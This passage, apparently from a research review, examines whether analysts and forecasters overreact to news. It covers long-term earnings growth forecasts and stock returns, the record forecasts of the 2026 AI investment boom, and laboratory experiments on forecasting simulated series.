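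The table is only weak evidence that overreaction grows with the horizon, even though the slopes in its first row do. Every column compares the same forecast, a single growth rate for the next three to five years, with actual growth over a different period. When the change in LTG covers three years, the slope is nearly the same in every column. De Bondt (1992), in a study written for investment professionals, found that the abnormal stock returns associated with analysts' earnings forecasts tended to grow with the forecast horizon.

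Bordalo and colleagues estimated the persistence of earnings growth from companies of similar age in the same industry. Low-LTG stocks beat high-LTG stocks by about 7 points a year among companies with low persistence, and by nearly 12 points among those with high persistence. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which overreaction was strongest for series that soon return to normal. But the gap is in returns, and a stock's price depends on earnings many years ahead. If investors misjudge a company's current strength by a given amount, the mistake affects more of those years when earnings are persistent. The gap could therefore be wider even if forecasters overreact proportionally less to news about persistent series.

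### Too little for next year, too much for later years

Near-term earnings forecasts err in the opposite direction. In *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly* (2019), Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, Philipp Krueger, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar ran the error-revision regression on forecasts of earnings per share one and two years ahead. The slope was positive, so analysts had revised too little. Bordalo and colleagues found some underreaction at these horizons in their own data, as did Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao.

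An analyst can underreact to news in next year's earnings forecast for a company and overreact to it in the long-term growth forecast. Suppose a company is expected to earn $1.10 per share next year and to grow by 10% a year after that, reaching $1.61 in year five. Good news then justifies a forecast of $1.30 for next year and 12% growth after that, reaching $2.05 in year five. The analyst raises next year's forecast only to $1.20 but raises the growth rate to 18%, which gives $2.33 in year five. The new forecast is 10 cents too low for next year, slightly too high by year three and 28 cents too high in year five.

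Analysts may be slow to revise their near-term forecasts partly because they dislike abandoning public positions. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) describes a study by John Beshears and Katherine Milkman of more than 6,200 analysts and about 3,500 companies between 1990 and 2008. Suppose a company reports quarterly earnings of 90 cents per share when one analyst had predicted $1.10 and another $1.00. Both should lower their full-year forecasts, and the first has more to correct. Beshears and Milkman found that analysts whose forecasts had been extreme and wrong revised their full-year forecasts by less than the others.

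De Bondt and Thaler found that one-year forecasts are too extreme, which is consistent with underreaction at that horizon. In the 89-country data, too, analysts revise their current-year forecasts too little, yet the forecasts are too extreme.

The contrast between near-term forecasts and LTG is some of the best evidence that the direction of the error depends on the horizon, because the same profession makes both, often about the same companies. But the forecasts differ in two other ways, either of which might matter as much as the horizon. Near-term forecasts are of earnings in dollars, while LTG is a growth rate. Analysts also receive quarterly results and guidance from managers that bear directly on next year's earnings, but they rely much more on their own judgement for later years.

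### Whether analysts believe their forecasts

Analysts may not believe the numbers they publish. Many work for banks and brokerages that earn fees when companies issue shares and when clients trade, and a pessimistic forecast can upset both the company and the clients who own its stock. Analysts' long-term forecasts are indeed too high on average, for both low-LTG and high-LTG companies.

Constant optimism would not produce the pattern described above. Suppose every analyst adds ten points to an unbiased forecast. If the unbiased forecast for a company is 12%, analysts publish 22%, and if good news raises the unbiased forecast to 15%, they publish 25%. The published forecast rises by the same three points as the unbiased one, and the error averages −10 points both before and after the news. In the error-revision regression, the optimism lowers the constant and leaves the slope at zero. It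 also doesn't change which companies have the highest forecasts, so it can't explain why those companies' stocks do worse than the rest.

Optimism that varies over time is harder to dismiss. Dechow, Amy Hutton and Sloan found in 2000 that LTG forecasts were especially optimistic around the time companies issued shares, and most optimistic when the analyst's employer was managing the sale. Young, fast-growing companies are the most likely to issue shares, often after a run of good results. If analysts inflate their forecasts for the deal and let them fall back afterwards, the slope will be negative even if every analyst privately judges the news correctly.

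Bordalo and colleagues reply that stock prices reflect what investors believe, whatever analysts think in private. If analysts merely repeat what excited investors want to hear, their forecasts still measure that excitement, and the returns around earnings announcements show that investors were disappointed. This reply works well for explaining stock prices but less well as evidence about forecasting, because investors who believed a sales pitch made a different mistake from investors who read too much into good earnings. De Bondt and Thaler found price reversals without using analysts' forecasts, which makes it less likely that sales pitches explain everything, but the reversals don't show what investors expected.

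The objection is weaker for large companies. Bordalo and colleagues' later LTG index for the whole market uses the median forecast for each company in the S&P 500. In December 2018 the typical company in the S&P 500 had 19 analysts, compared with four for the typical company outside it, so one bank's interest in a deal would have little effect on the median.

Analysts may also have less reason to take care over long-term forecasts. Clients can compare a quarterly forecast with the result within weeks, but few will go back to check a five-year growth rate. Any resulting carelessness would be a cause of overreaction rather than an alternative to it, and a client who relied on the forecast would still need to discount it.

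Analysts' general optimism also makes it hard to tell whether they overreact to bad news. Overreaction should make their forecasts for low-LTG companies too low, but these forecasts are too high, perhaps because general optimism outweighs the overreaction, or perhaps because there is none. The evidence of overreaction from forecast errors is therefore strongest for companies that have been doing well, while in De Bondt and Thaler's price data most of the reversal came from stocks that had done badly.

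## Growth expectations for the whole stock market, 2020 to 2026

Analysts' mistakes about individual companies affect the whole market only if analysts become too hopeful about most companies, or about the largest ones, at the same time. If they overrate some companies and underrate others, the mistakes could cancel out, and an investor who owned every stock would hardly notice. In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (first circulated in 2020, published in 2024), Bordalo and colleagues argue that analysts do become too hopeful about many companies at once. The AI boom has since pushed analysts' long-term forecasts to record levels, which offers a real-time test of this claim.

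### The index and later returns

The study combines analysts' forecasts into one index for the S&P 500, starting in December 1981. Each month it takes the median LTG for each company and averages these medians, weighting each company by its market value:

LTGₜ = Σᵢ wᵢₜ LTGᵢₜ

Here wᵢₜ is company i's share of total market value in month t. The index averages about 12% a year, and its standard deviation (its typical distance from that average) is roughly 1.7 percentage points.

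Bordalo and colleagues used the index to predict stock returns after each month from December 1981 to December 2015. They did the same with analysts' forecasts of earnings growth in the first and second years ahead. The slopes below are in standard deviations:

| Forecast | Returns over 1 year | Returns over 3 years | Returns over 5 years | Share of five-year variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
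| LTG | −0.24 | −0.40 | −0.43 | 25% |
| Growth in the first year | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 3% |
| Growth in the second year | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 6% |

When forecasts of long-term earnings growth (LTG) were high, later stock returns were low. Short-term forecasts did little to predict returns. In this period, $100 in the stock market grew to about $152 over an average five-year span. The study's figures imply that it grew to only about $132 when LTG started one standard deviation above its average.

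The rows differ in more than horizon, because short-term growth forecasts depend heavily on the starting level of earnings. If earnings fall from $100 to $60 in a recession and analysts expect $90 next year, they are forecasting 50% growth without being optimistic. Expected one-year growth peaked in 2009 for this kind of reason, but LTG did not peak that year. The forecasts from 89 countries also give a conflicting result on which horizon predicts reversals.

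### From good news to low returns

In the proposed explanation, analysts raise their forecasts of long-term earnings growth (LTG) after several years of good earnings, when earnings are high compared with their smoothed level five years before. This response and LTG's tendency to drift back toward its average explain about a third of the variation in its yearly changes. Other news, such as the arrival of a new technology, may account for some of the rest.

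Analysts then raise LTG, their forecast of long-term earnings growth, too far. Bordalo and colleagues regressed the forecast error (actual earnings growth over the next five years minus LTG) on the latest one-year change in LTG and on its level a year earlier. The slope on the change was −0.84, so earnings growth tended to fall short of forecasts after analysts had become more optimistic. The slope on the earlier level was −0.22, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is better evidence that analysts revise LTG too much than that its level is too extreme. As with single companies, the overreaction appears even in median forecasts.

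When the same two variables predict five-year stock returns, the slope on the change in LTG is −0.64. These slopes are in standard deviations, so they cannot be compared with the slopes for single companies, which are in percentage points. A typical yearly change in LTG is 0.62 standard deviations of LTG itself. A typical increase was followed by five-year returns about 0.4 standard deviations lower, which left investors with roughly 12% less money after five years.

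Overly optimistic growth forecasts would lower returns. Suppose investors want to earn 8% a year and expect a company's earnings to grow by 15% a year for five years, but earnings grow by only 10% a year. Year-five earnings will then be a fifth lower than expected. If the starting share price reflects expected earnings and the final price reflects actual earnings, investors overpay by 25% at the start. Ignoring dividends, they earn about 3.3% a year instead of 8%.

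In 1999 and 2000, LTG and stock prices relative to dividends were both very high, and returns over the next five years were poor. Both measures fell sharply in the 2008 financial crisis, and high returns followed. The 2008 episode is useful because single companies provide little evidence about overreaction to bad news. But growth expectations may not explain the whole fall in prices in 2008, since Gandhi and colleagues attribute part of it to exaggerated expectations of future risk premiums.

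The study also tests whether mistaken growth forecasts explain why high prices are usually followed by low returns. It starts from an approximation that links prices to what happens afterwards:

pₜ − dₜ = constant + Σₛ αˢgₜ₊₁₊ₛ − Σₛ αˢrₜ₊₁₊ₛ

Here p and d are the logarithms of price and dividends, g is dividend growth, r is the stock return, s counts future years from zero, and α is about 0.98. If stocks are expensive relative to dividends, either dividends must grow quickly or returns must be low. Rational investors might knowingly accept low returns, but overoptimistic investors would be repeatedly disappointed by them.

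Bordalo and colleagues tried to separate the two cases by removing from later returns the part associated with later changes and errors in LTG. If investors were rational, these changes and errors would be unpredictable, and removing them would not affect how well the price-dividend ratio predicts returns. The slope on the ratio barely changed for one-year returns, but for five-year returns it shrank from −0.82 to −0.17. So most of the ratio's ability to predict five-year returns seems to come from forecasts that later proved wrong. The test would overstate the role of these forecasts if analysts cut LTG because prices had fallen for some other reason.

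### About seven separate periods

The return regressions use around 400 months, but each month's outcome is the return over the next five years, so the outcomes for neighbouring months cover nearly the same period. The starting dates span about 33 years, enough for only about seven five-year periods that don't overlap. Much of the variation comes from the internet crash and the recovery from the financial crisis. Bordalo and colleagues widen their margins of error to allow for the overlap, but such corrections are not very reliable with so few separate periods.

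They reply mainly by repeating the analysis on individual companies, with more than 370,000 monthly observations. Comparing companies within the same year removes anything that affected the whole market. A rise in a company's LTG again predicted disappointing earnings and low returns, and the link between the two was only somewhat weaker without 1998–2002 and 2007–2009.

This makes the mechanism less likely to be a coincidence in two episodes. But the comparison removes the market-wide waves of optimism that the index is meant to capture, so it adds none to the seven or so periods. Analysts could overreact to news about individual companies and still be roughly right about the market.

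Noise is a smaller worry here, though it can make the slope negative even when forecasts are unbiased. When Bordalo and colleagues used only the part of each change in LTG that past earnings growth predicted, the errors were still predictable. Random survey noise also would not explain why changes in LTG predict stock returns.

### Whether analysts copy the market

An analyst who has no idea how fast a company will grow could report whatever growth rate would justify its share price. LTG would then be high whenever prices were high, for any reason, and would be no evidence of beliefs.

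LTG still predicts five-year returns when the price-dividend ratio is added to the regression, which suggests that it contains information the ratio does not. Its slope shrinks from −0.43 to −0.24 but remains statistically significant. The ratio alone explains 48% of the variation in returns, and adding LTG raises this only to 52%. Bordalo and colleagues point out that this is a demanding test, because prices should already reflect investors' beliefs and LTG measures those beliefs imperfectly.

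They also show that analysts respond to earnings. Strong past earnings growth predicts increases in LTG even after controlling for the previous year's stock return, which adds little predictive power. This check covers only 76 quarters because it also uses a survey of financial officers.

Unexpected changes in LTG have a correlation of only 0.07 with unexpected stock returns in the same year. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that analysts copy prices. It is also a slight problem for the theory, since prices should rise when investors become more optimistic. In the test with the price-dividend ratio, good news about LTG was associated with higher returns, so the two may be related with a delay.

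Prices also affect the index through its weights. Suppose a market has two companies. One is worth $60 billion, earns $1 billion and has an LTG of 40%. The other is worth $40 billion, earns $4 billion and has an LTG of 5%. Weighting by market value gives an index of 26%, but their combined earnings would grow by only 12% in the first year. If shares of companies with a high LTG become more expensive, the index rises even though no analyst has changed a forecast. Stefan Nagel and Zhengyang Xu weight companies by earnings instead. Their index has a 95% correlation with this value-weighted one, so the choice of weights makes little difference to the index's ups and downs, although it could affect its level.

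Another possibility is that investors take more risk in good times. John Cochrane argued in 2001 that the high prices of the internet boom came at the top of a long expansion, when people may have been unusually willing to hold stocks for a low return. LTG would also be high at such times, and low returns would follow without investors having made any mistake. When Bordalo and colleagues controlled for three standard measures of the returns investors require, the slope on LTG stayed between about −0.4 and −0.6. More importantly, a greater appetite for risk would not make earnings fall short of analysts' forecasts, though it could still explain some of the high prices.

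### Two rival accounts

Two other pairs of economists also explain stock prices by investors' beliefs about growth, but disagree about which beliefs matter.

In *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations* (2021), Ricardo De la O and Sean Myers built an index from analysts' short-term forecasts and showed that it moves closely with the market's price-earnings ratio. They later argued that investors' mistakes are about short-term growth in real earnings. When investors overestimate inflation, they are too pessimistic about real earnings, and stock returns are later high. If this is right, stock prices are poor evidence that the mistakes are in long-term forecasts.

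Bordalo and colleagues reply that the close link between short-term forecasts and the price-earnings ratio does not show that the forecasts are mistaken, because both can move when current earnings are temporarily high or low. The forecasts barely predict five-year returns. They predict ten-year returns, but not after controlling for LTG. The inflation result may come from a single episode, in which the high inflation of the 1970s gave way to low inflation and a rising stock market in the 1980s.

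That last argument is fair, but one could make a similar argument about LTG and the internet boom. Expected inflation also has some predictive power of its own, since adding it to LTG raises the explained share of the variation in five-year returns from 25% to 40%.

The two sides also disagree about a test of whether high prices precede disappointing long-term growth. De la O and Myers treated LTG as a forecast of growth between years three and five. Bordalo and colleagues say it covers the whole of the next three to five years, and that LTG passes the test under this definition. It passes only narrowly, with p-values of 0.055 and 0.077 in two versions of the test, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

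Nagel and Xu found that returns are low when dividends have recently grown quickly, and that people also expect faster earnings growth at those times. In their account, investors base their view of normal growth on the growth they have lived through. Bordalo and colleagues object that Nagel and Xu did not tie the low returns to errors in anyone's forecasts. Rapid dividend growth might instead lower returns by raising people's consumption and making them more willing to take risks.

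However, Nagel and Xu's measure, past dividend growth, predicts returns better. It explains 48% of the variation in five-year returns, almost twice as much as LTG. Together the two explain 59%, and both remain significant, so each seems to contain information the other lacks. The case for LTG depends less on its predictive power than on researchers' ability to compare it with actual earnings and see the error.

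### Investment

The same optimism might affect the wider economy. *Long-Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2023) links rising LTG to investment booms and later busts. Companies have more reason to build when they expect rapid growth, and high share prices make raising money cheaper. If growth then disappoints, they have more capacity than they need and cut investment. A bust does not prove that the earlier optimism was excessive, since companies also stop building once they have the capacity they wanted. Telling the two cases apart again requires looking at forecast errors.

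### Long-term forecasts in the AI boom

In 2026 an investment boom, rising profits and rising LTG came together. Reuters' *Higher bar for corporate profit growth poses challenge for US stock market* (2026) put a very strong first quarter for American companies down to massive spending on AI infrastructure and a solid economy. Analysts then raised their long-term forecasts at great speed. The research firm of the market strategist Ed Yardeni follows these forecasts week by week:

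| Date | S&P 500 | Information technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in 2000 | 18.7% | 28.7% |
| Week of June 18, 2026 | 23.1% | 38.0% |
| Later in summer 2026 | 25.5% | 43.5% |

In the week of May 5, Yardeni QuickTakes' *Earnings-Led Meltup* put the S&P 500 figure at 20.2%, above the 18.6% it gave for the 2000 peak but below a high reached during the pandemic. By the summer, Yardeni QuickTakes reported that both figures in the last row were records. The pandemic comparison is less reassuring than it looks because earnings were depressed then, whereas in 2026 analysts were forecasting very fast growth from record earnings.

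Growth of 25.5% a year would double earnings in three years and triple them in five. At 43.5% a year, technology companies' earnings would be six times as high after five years.

Other estimates of expected growth are much lower. In October 2025, Advisor Perspectives republished a Bloomberg column by Nir Kaissar that put expected growth over the next three to five years at 10% a year, using estimates compiled by Bloomberg. The date may explain some of the gap, since Yardeni's figure rose by more than five points between early May and the summer of 2026. Weighting is a less likely reason, because Kaissar also weighted companies by market value. Providers may survey different analysts, keep old forecasts for different lengths of time, or treat extreme forecasts differently. A few companies with tiny starting earnings and very high expected growth could raise an average a lot if a provider includes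 them. It is unclear how much each of these matters, so it is safer to compare a provider's figure with its own past figures than with another provider's.

### How much growth the forecasts require

Actual earnings have also grown very quickly. In late June, FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) estimated that S&P 500 earnings for the second quarter were 23.1% higher than a year earlier, up from an estimate of 18.8% at the end of March. By November, according to MarketWatch's *This is the biggest threat to the AI-powered bull market* (2026), earnings were on course to grow by more than 30% over the year. In May, analysts had expected only 21.4%, which fits the usual underreaction in near-term forecasts. Yardeni QuickTakes noted that some of the growth was not in operating income, the measure LTG is supposed to forecast.

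One year of high earnings growth is not enough to confirm a five-year forecast. Suppose earnings grow by 30% in 2026 and then by 16.3% in 2027, as analysts expected in November. They would still have to grow by about 18% a year for three more years to meet the May forecast of 20.2% a year over five years, and by about 27% a year to meet the summer forecast of 25.5%. Kaissar puts average annual earnings growth since the 1950s at close to 7%.

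The 2027 forecast may also be too high. FactSet found that earnings forecasts made a year ahead have been 5.9% too high on average over the past 25 years, though they were too low in nine of those years (MarketWatch, *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year*, 2026). If the 2027 forecast is too high by that average, earnings will grow about 10% that year instead of the forecast of about 16.5%.

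### What to expect if the earlier pattern holds

Earnings growth should fall short of the forecasts by more than usual. The shortfall has to be larger than usual because analysts are nearly always too optimistic about the long term. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, applied Bordalo and colleagues' research to the 2026 forecasts in a blog post summarised by Puresource News. He calculated that since 1985 analysts had forecast growth of 13% a year for S&P 500 companies, while actual growth was about 7%. A shortfall of about six percentage points would therefore be normal, though the weighting of the index may account for part of it.

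If earnings grow as forecast in 2026 and 2027 and then by 7% a year, growth will average about 13% a year over the five years. That would be seven points below the May forecast, which is close to the usual shortfall, but twelve points below the summer forecast.

Stock returns should be poor too. If the relationship estimated up to 2015 is extended in a straight line, $100 invested at an LTG of 20.2% would become about $77 after five years, and $100 invested at an LTG of 25.5% would become about $49. The prediction of poor returns is more credible than these amounts, which are too crude to use as forecasts. The calculation assumes that Yardeni's series has the same scale as the original index, and it extends a line fitted mostly to LTG values between 10% and 16% far beyond that range.

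Technology stocks should do worse than the rest. In the earlier data, periods of market-wide optimism were followed by much larger disappointments for the tenth of companies with the highest LTG, and hardly any for the tenth with the lowest. The gap in returns between the two groups was usually 5.5 percentage points a year, but Bordalo and colleagues estimate that it widened to 23.5 points when the market's LTG started at 15.5%. In 2026, the forecast for technology companies was 18 points above that for the whole index, compared with 10 points at the peak in 2000.

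Stock prices are the main reason to doubt that 2026 will repeat 2000, because investors seem reluctant to pay for the growth that analysts forecast. Yardeni (2026) reported in *Irrational Exuberance In S&P 500 FEMO?* that expected earnings had risen by 31% by late October while the index had risen by only 13.3%, so the price of stocks relative to expected earnings had fallen by 13.5%. If investors already doubt the forecasts, earnings could fall short of them without causing especially low returns.

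Some investors draw the opposite conclusion. MarketWatch reported in November that Andy Constan of Damped Spring Advisors had warned of a bubble in projected earnings instead of stock prices. A price-earnings ratio of 19 looks moderate only if companies earn as much as expected. At last count, stocks were still expensive relative to dividends, the measure used in Bordalo and colleagues' study. Kaissar gave a dividend yield of 1.2% in October 2025, so investors were paying more than 80 times yearly dividends.

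Earnings close to the 2026 forecasts would be clear evidence against overreaction in this case. AI may have changed how fast large companies can grow, in which case a forecast based on the past would have been too low. If earnings fell well short but stocks did well, analysts would have overreacted without investors following them, and the link from LTG to returns would be in doubt. Low returns despite earnings on target would also count against the theory, since something other than disappointing earnings growth would have caused them.

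The outcome of the forecasts from the summer of 2026 is not yet known because they cover periods that end between 2029 and 2031. Even then, they will add only one more episode to the seven or so in the original data.

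## Experiments with simulated series of different persistence, 2017 to 2026

In the surveys of professional forecasters that Bordalo and colleagues studied in 2020, overreaction seemed stronger in series whose shocks fade faster. Across 22 economic series, they found a correlation of 0.49 between a series' estimated persistence and its error-revision coefficient, with less persistent series having more negative coefficients. The correlation was 0.37 (p = 0.08) when they used the median forecaster's coefficient instead of pooling all forecasters.

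Afrouzi and colleagues found the same tendency in stock analysts' forecasts of next-quarter sales. Analysts underreacted for most companies, as they do with near-term earnings. But the coefficient was lower for companies whose sales growth was less persistent, and for some it was negative.

### Why the survey pattern is weak evidence

The 22 economic series have a narrow range of persistence, from about 0.8 to 1 per quarter. They also overlap, because four variables appear twice, once from each survey, and the short-term interest rates move together.

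Bordalo and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which forecasters exaggerate all news by the same proportion, which they estimate at about 50%. The model correctly predicts more negative coefficients for less persistent series, but the predicted difference is tiny. With 50% exaggeration, the coefficient should be −0.31 for a series with a persistence of 0.8 and −0.30 for one with a persistence of 1. The actual coefficients ran from −0.59 for federal government spending to 0.34 for unemployment, so something else must explain most of the spread.

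The regression also works badly for series with low persistence. If a series has no persistence, a rational forecaster always predicts the long-run mean and never revises, so there are no revisions to compare with the errors. The *Internet Appendix* by Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues derives a formula for the margin of error when forecasters overreact mildly. For the same number of forecasts, the formula gives a margin about nine times as wide at a persistence of 0.1 as at 0.9.

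Random noise in forecasts adds to the problem because it can look like overreaction. Suppose forecasters are unbiased, but each forecast contains random noise with a tenth of the variance of the shocks to the series. For forecasts one period ahead, the coefficient would be −0.10 at a persistence of 0.9 and −0.42 at 0.2, because genuine revisions are smaller when persistence is lower, while the noise stays the same size. Noise alone could therefore produce the ranking. Bordalo and colleagues guarded against noise by predicting errors at one horizon from revisions at another, and still found overreaction. Their method would not remove noise common to a forecaster's figures for both horizons.

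### The forecasting task

Researchers can avoid these problems by simulating the series. They then know its persistence and mean, so they can calculate the rational forecast at any horizon.

Afrouzi and colleagues ran their first experiment in February 2017 with 207 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. A computer generated a separate AR(1) series for each person, with a mean of zero, shocks with a standard deviation of 20, and a persistence picked at random from 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Participants saw the last 40 values on a chart and were told only that the values came from a "stable random process". In each of 40 rounds, they marked their forecasts of the next two values on the chart and then saw the next value.

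Participants earned a fixed $1.80 plus a dollar for every 600 points they scored for accuracy. An exact forecast scored 100 points, one that missed by 5 scored 75, and one that missed by 20 or more scored nothing. A rational forecaster would have scored about 2,800 points, and the average participant scored about 2,000.

Later experiments changed the horizon, the instructions, the chart or the pay. About 2,300 people took part in the five experiments together.

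### Measuring implied persistence

To find the persistence that participants acted on, Afrouzi and colleagues fitted a line through their forecasts and the latest values:

Fₜxₜ₊₁ = c + ρˢxₜ + residual

The slope ρˢ is the implied persistence. If the latest value is 20 points higher and forecasts are on average 17 points higher, implied persistence is 0.85. A rational forecaster's slope would equal the true persistence ρ. Forecast noise unrelated to the latest value makes the slope less precise but does not bias it, which is a large advantage over the error-revision coefficient.

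| True persistence | Implied persistence | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1.0 |

Participants adjusted their forecasts to the persistence of the series they saw, but not enough. Even when the latest value did not help predict the next one, their forecasts moved by almost half of the latest value. Here overreaction was stronger for less persistent series, whether measured as a difference or a ratio.

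For a persistence of 1, the slope of 0.99 on the latest value alone makes the forecasts look a little better than they were. When Afrouzi and colleagues added earlier values to the regression, they found that participants in this group expected roughly a sixth of the latest change to be repeated, so they were following trends in a series that has none.

Participants had enough data to do better, since a simple statistical procedure that used only the values seen so far came close to the rational forecast. The procedure's implied persistence was about equal to the true one. The gap between participants' forecasts and the procedure's barely changed over the 40 rounds, so practice did not help much.

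Stian Reimers and Nigel Harvey had already found in 2011 that people overestimate the persistence of series that soon return to normal. Their experiments had 2,434 participants and used persistence values of 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

### Forecasts five and ten periods ahead

In June 2017, Afrouzi and colleagues asked 128 new participants to forecast the next value and the value five periods ahead. In March 2021, they asked another 184 to forecast the next value and the value ten periods ahead. They took the slope of the distant forecast on the latest value and converted it to a rate per period, which they compared with the true persistence. For example, a slope of 0.25 two periods ahead implies a persistence of 0.5. The implied persistence exceeded the true persistence by more at longer horizons.

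The excess also grew in absolute terms. In the standard version of the 2021 experiment, each extra point in the latest value raised one-period-ahead forecasts by 0.15 points too much and two-period-ahead forecasts by 0.21 points too much. These figures are lower than most of the differences in the table because they pool all six levels of persistence and give more weight to the more persistent series, which vary more.

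A rise in overreaction between one and two periods ahead is not very informative, because a forecaster who simply overestimates persistence would also produce it. As in the earlier growth example, that forecaster's excess response would fade at longer horizons. When forecasting the next value, participants treated the series with a persistence of 0.6 as if its persistence were 0.85. If they had applied 0.85 at every step, their forecasts ten periods ahead would have moved by 0.20 points for each point in the latest value, compared with a rational response of 0.006.

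The actual response seems to have been much larger than the rational one. Afrouzi and colleagues used a model in which people rely too much on the latest value when they judge the long-run mean. They fitted it to the next-period forecasts, and its predictions were very close to participants' ten-period forecasts. For this series, the model implies a ten-period response of a little under half a point. The excess over the rational response therefore grew from 0.25 points for the next value to more than 0.4 points ten periods ahead. The ratio of the actual to the rational response rose from 1.4 to about 70, but this ratio is a poor measure of the size of the error when the rational response is so small.

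### Training, pay and changes to the chart

People recruited online may know little statistics, so Afrouzi and colleagues repeated the task in 2018 with 204 undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT. They told 110 of the students that the series was an AR(1) with a fixed mean and persistence, and showed them the formula without the parameter values. They told the other 94 only that it was a stable random process.

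The formula made no statistically significant difference. Implied persistence was 0.56 without the formula and 0.65 with it when true persistence was 0.2, and 0.86 without it and 0.88 with it when true persistence was 0.6. Despite their training, the students did about as badly as the participants on Mechanical Turk.

Higher pay didn't reduce overreaction either. In the last experiment, about 350 people were given series with persistence below 1 and made forecasts for 40 rounds at a higher rate of pay and 40 at a lower one. Their excess response was 0.30 at the lower rate and 0.33 at the higher one, a difference well within the margin of error.

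Two changes to the chart did reduce overreaction. Some participants in the 2021 experiment saw a red line at zero, the true mean. Others had to click on the value from ten periods earlier before they could enter each forecast. The table gives the excess response to each point in the latest value:

| Chart | One period ahead | Two periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Red line at the mean | 0.03 | 0.00 |
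| Click on an older value | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The margins of error are about ±0.1, so it is uncertain which change had the larger effect. Participants may also have placed their forecasts nearer to the red line because it was there, regardless of what they believed about the mean. This objection applies less to the click, because the older value was usually not at the mean. Both changes drew people's attention away from the latest value, which supports the idea that they normally give it too much attention.

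Telling participants in words that the long-run mean was zero had a weaker effect. It reduced the excess response from 0.33 to between 0.23 and 0.26, depending on the specification, and the reduction was at best marginally significant.

### Participants who know the whole process

The MIT students knew the form of the process but still had to estimate its parameters. Duffy and colleagues removed this difficulty in June 2024 by giving 124 students at the University of Osaka the full formula, including the persistence (0 or 0.6), the size of the shocks and the constant that set the long-run mean at 75. The students had to pass a quiz on the formula before starting, and it stayed on their screens throughout.

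In each of 40 rounds, the students forecast the current value, which they had not yet seen, and the next one. Half of them also received a private hint each round, equal to the current value plus random noise. Duffy and colleagues measured implied persistence by comparing each student's two forecasts. A student who forecasts 4 points above 75 for the current value and 3 points above 75 for the next is acting as if persistence were 0.75.

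| True persistence | Private hints | Implied persistence | Error-revision coefficient, individuals | Error-revision coefficient, median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.64 | −0.68 | −0.93 |
| 0.6 | No | 0.76 | −0.38 | −0.46 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.54 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0.76 |

Full information did not eliminate the bias. Implied persistence was higher than true persistence in all four groups, though the difference could be due to chance in the group with hints and a true persistence of 0.6.

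The result for a persistence of 0 without hints is the hardest to interpret, though it looks the most striking. These students had been told, in effect, that the best forecast was always 75, so neither of a student's two forecasts should ever have moved. The implied persistence of 0.64 could partly reflect passing hunches that shifted both forecasts at once, rather than a response to past values. Random variation in the forecasts alone would give an error-revision coefficient of about −0.5, and −0.68 is not clearly different from that.

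The students who forecast the series with a persistence of 0.6 and received no hints provide firmer evidence. Taking the median of about thirty forecasts should cancel most of the noise that is unrelated between students and bring the coefficient close to zero, but it stayed at −0.46. The students seem to have overreacted together to the values they had all seen. But with only 39 rounds, this coefficient just misses statistical significance.

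In the groups with hints, individual forecasters overreacted while their median forecast underreacted. Without hints, the median did not underreact. This fits the earlier example of forty forecasters with separate noisy readings, and it supports the explanation that consensus forecasts so often hide overreaction because forecasters have private information.

The hints also removed the link between persistence and the error-revision coefficient, which was about −0.3 in both groups. Yet implied persistence was still much further from the truth when true persistence was 0, a difference that the coefficient alone would not have shown.

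Students with hints could have overreacted because they trusted the hints too much. Duffy and colleagues checked this for the 55 students in these groups with negative coefficients. They found that 80% overestimated persistence, and some of these students also trusted the hints too much. Another 13% trusted the hints too much but did not overestimate persistence.

In all four groups, the forecasts implied a long-run mean between 74 and 75. Duffy and colleagues conclude that students knew the long-run mean but expected the series to return to it more slowly than it did. Afrouzi and colleagues prefer the explanation that people shift their estimate of the long-run mean up after high values and down after low ones. The result is also compatible with this explanation, because the students' shifting estimates would still have averaged about 75. Forecasts further ahead could distinguish the two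 mistakes, but the students forecast only the next value.

### From the laboratory to professional forecasters

Afrouzi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to series, so the differences between groups must come from the persistence of the series and not from the kind of people forecasting it. Surveys can't establish this. It is harder to determine whether professional forecasters, who work very differently, make the same mistake.

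Participants in the first experiment spent an average of about ten seconds on each of the 40 rounds. Professionals have models, colleagues and more time, and some may avoid the bias altogether. In d'Arienzo's study of interest rate forecasts, the most accurate quarter of forecasters did not show it. But participants learned the outcome of a ten-period forecast within a couple of minutes, while professionals may take less care over distant forecasts that few people will check, as with LTG.

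Professionals mostly forecast series with a quarterly persistence above 0.8, a range in which the experiments show little overreaction one period ahead. But persistence depends on the length of the period. A quarterly persistence of 0.9 is equivalent to a yearly one of 0.66, and only about 1.5% of a shock remains after ten years. If overreaction depends on how much of a shock should remain at the target date, as the results for longer horizons suggest, then a ten-year forecast of such a series resembles the experiments with a persistence of 0.

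These experiments cannot reproduce a long-run mean that moves. Every series reverted to a fixed mean, except those with a persistence of 1, so nearly any change in a distant forecast was a mistake. In a real economy, the normal rate of growth can change, and news about this year may contain some information about it. In *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025) studied individual professionals' forecasts at short, medium and very long horizons. They found that revisions fitted a model in which forecasters try to separate a moving trend they can't observe directly from temporary ups and downs.

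Such forecasters should sometimes revise their long-term forecasts. Suppose growth jumps from 2% to 6%, and a tenth of such a surprise usually turns out to be permanent. The ten-year forecast should then rise by 0.4 points. If growth instead had the fixed mean and persistence of the earlier growth example, the forecast should rise by only 0.004 points, and a revision of 0.4 points would be a hundred times too large.

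## Ten-year economic forecasts from 89 countries, and the objection from noise

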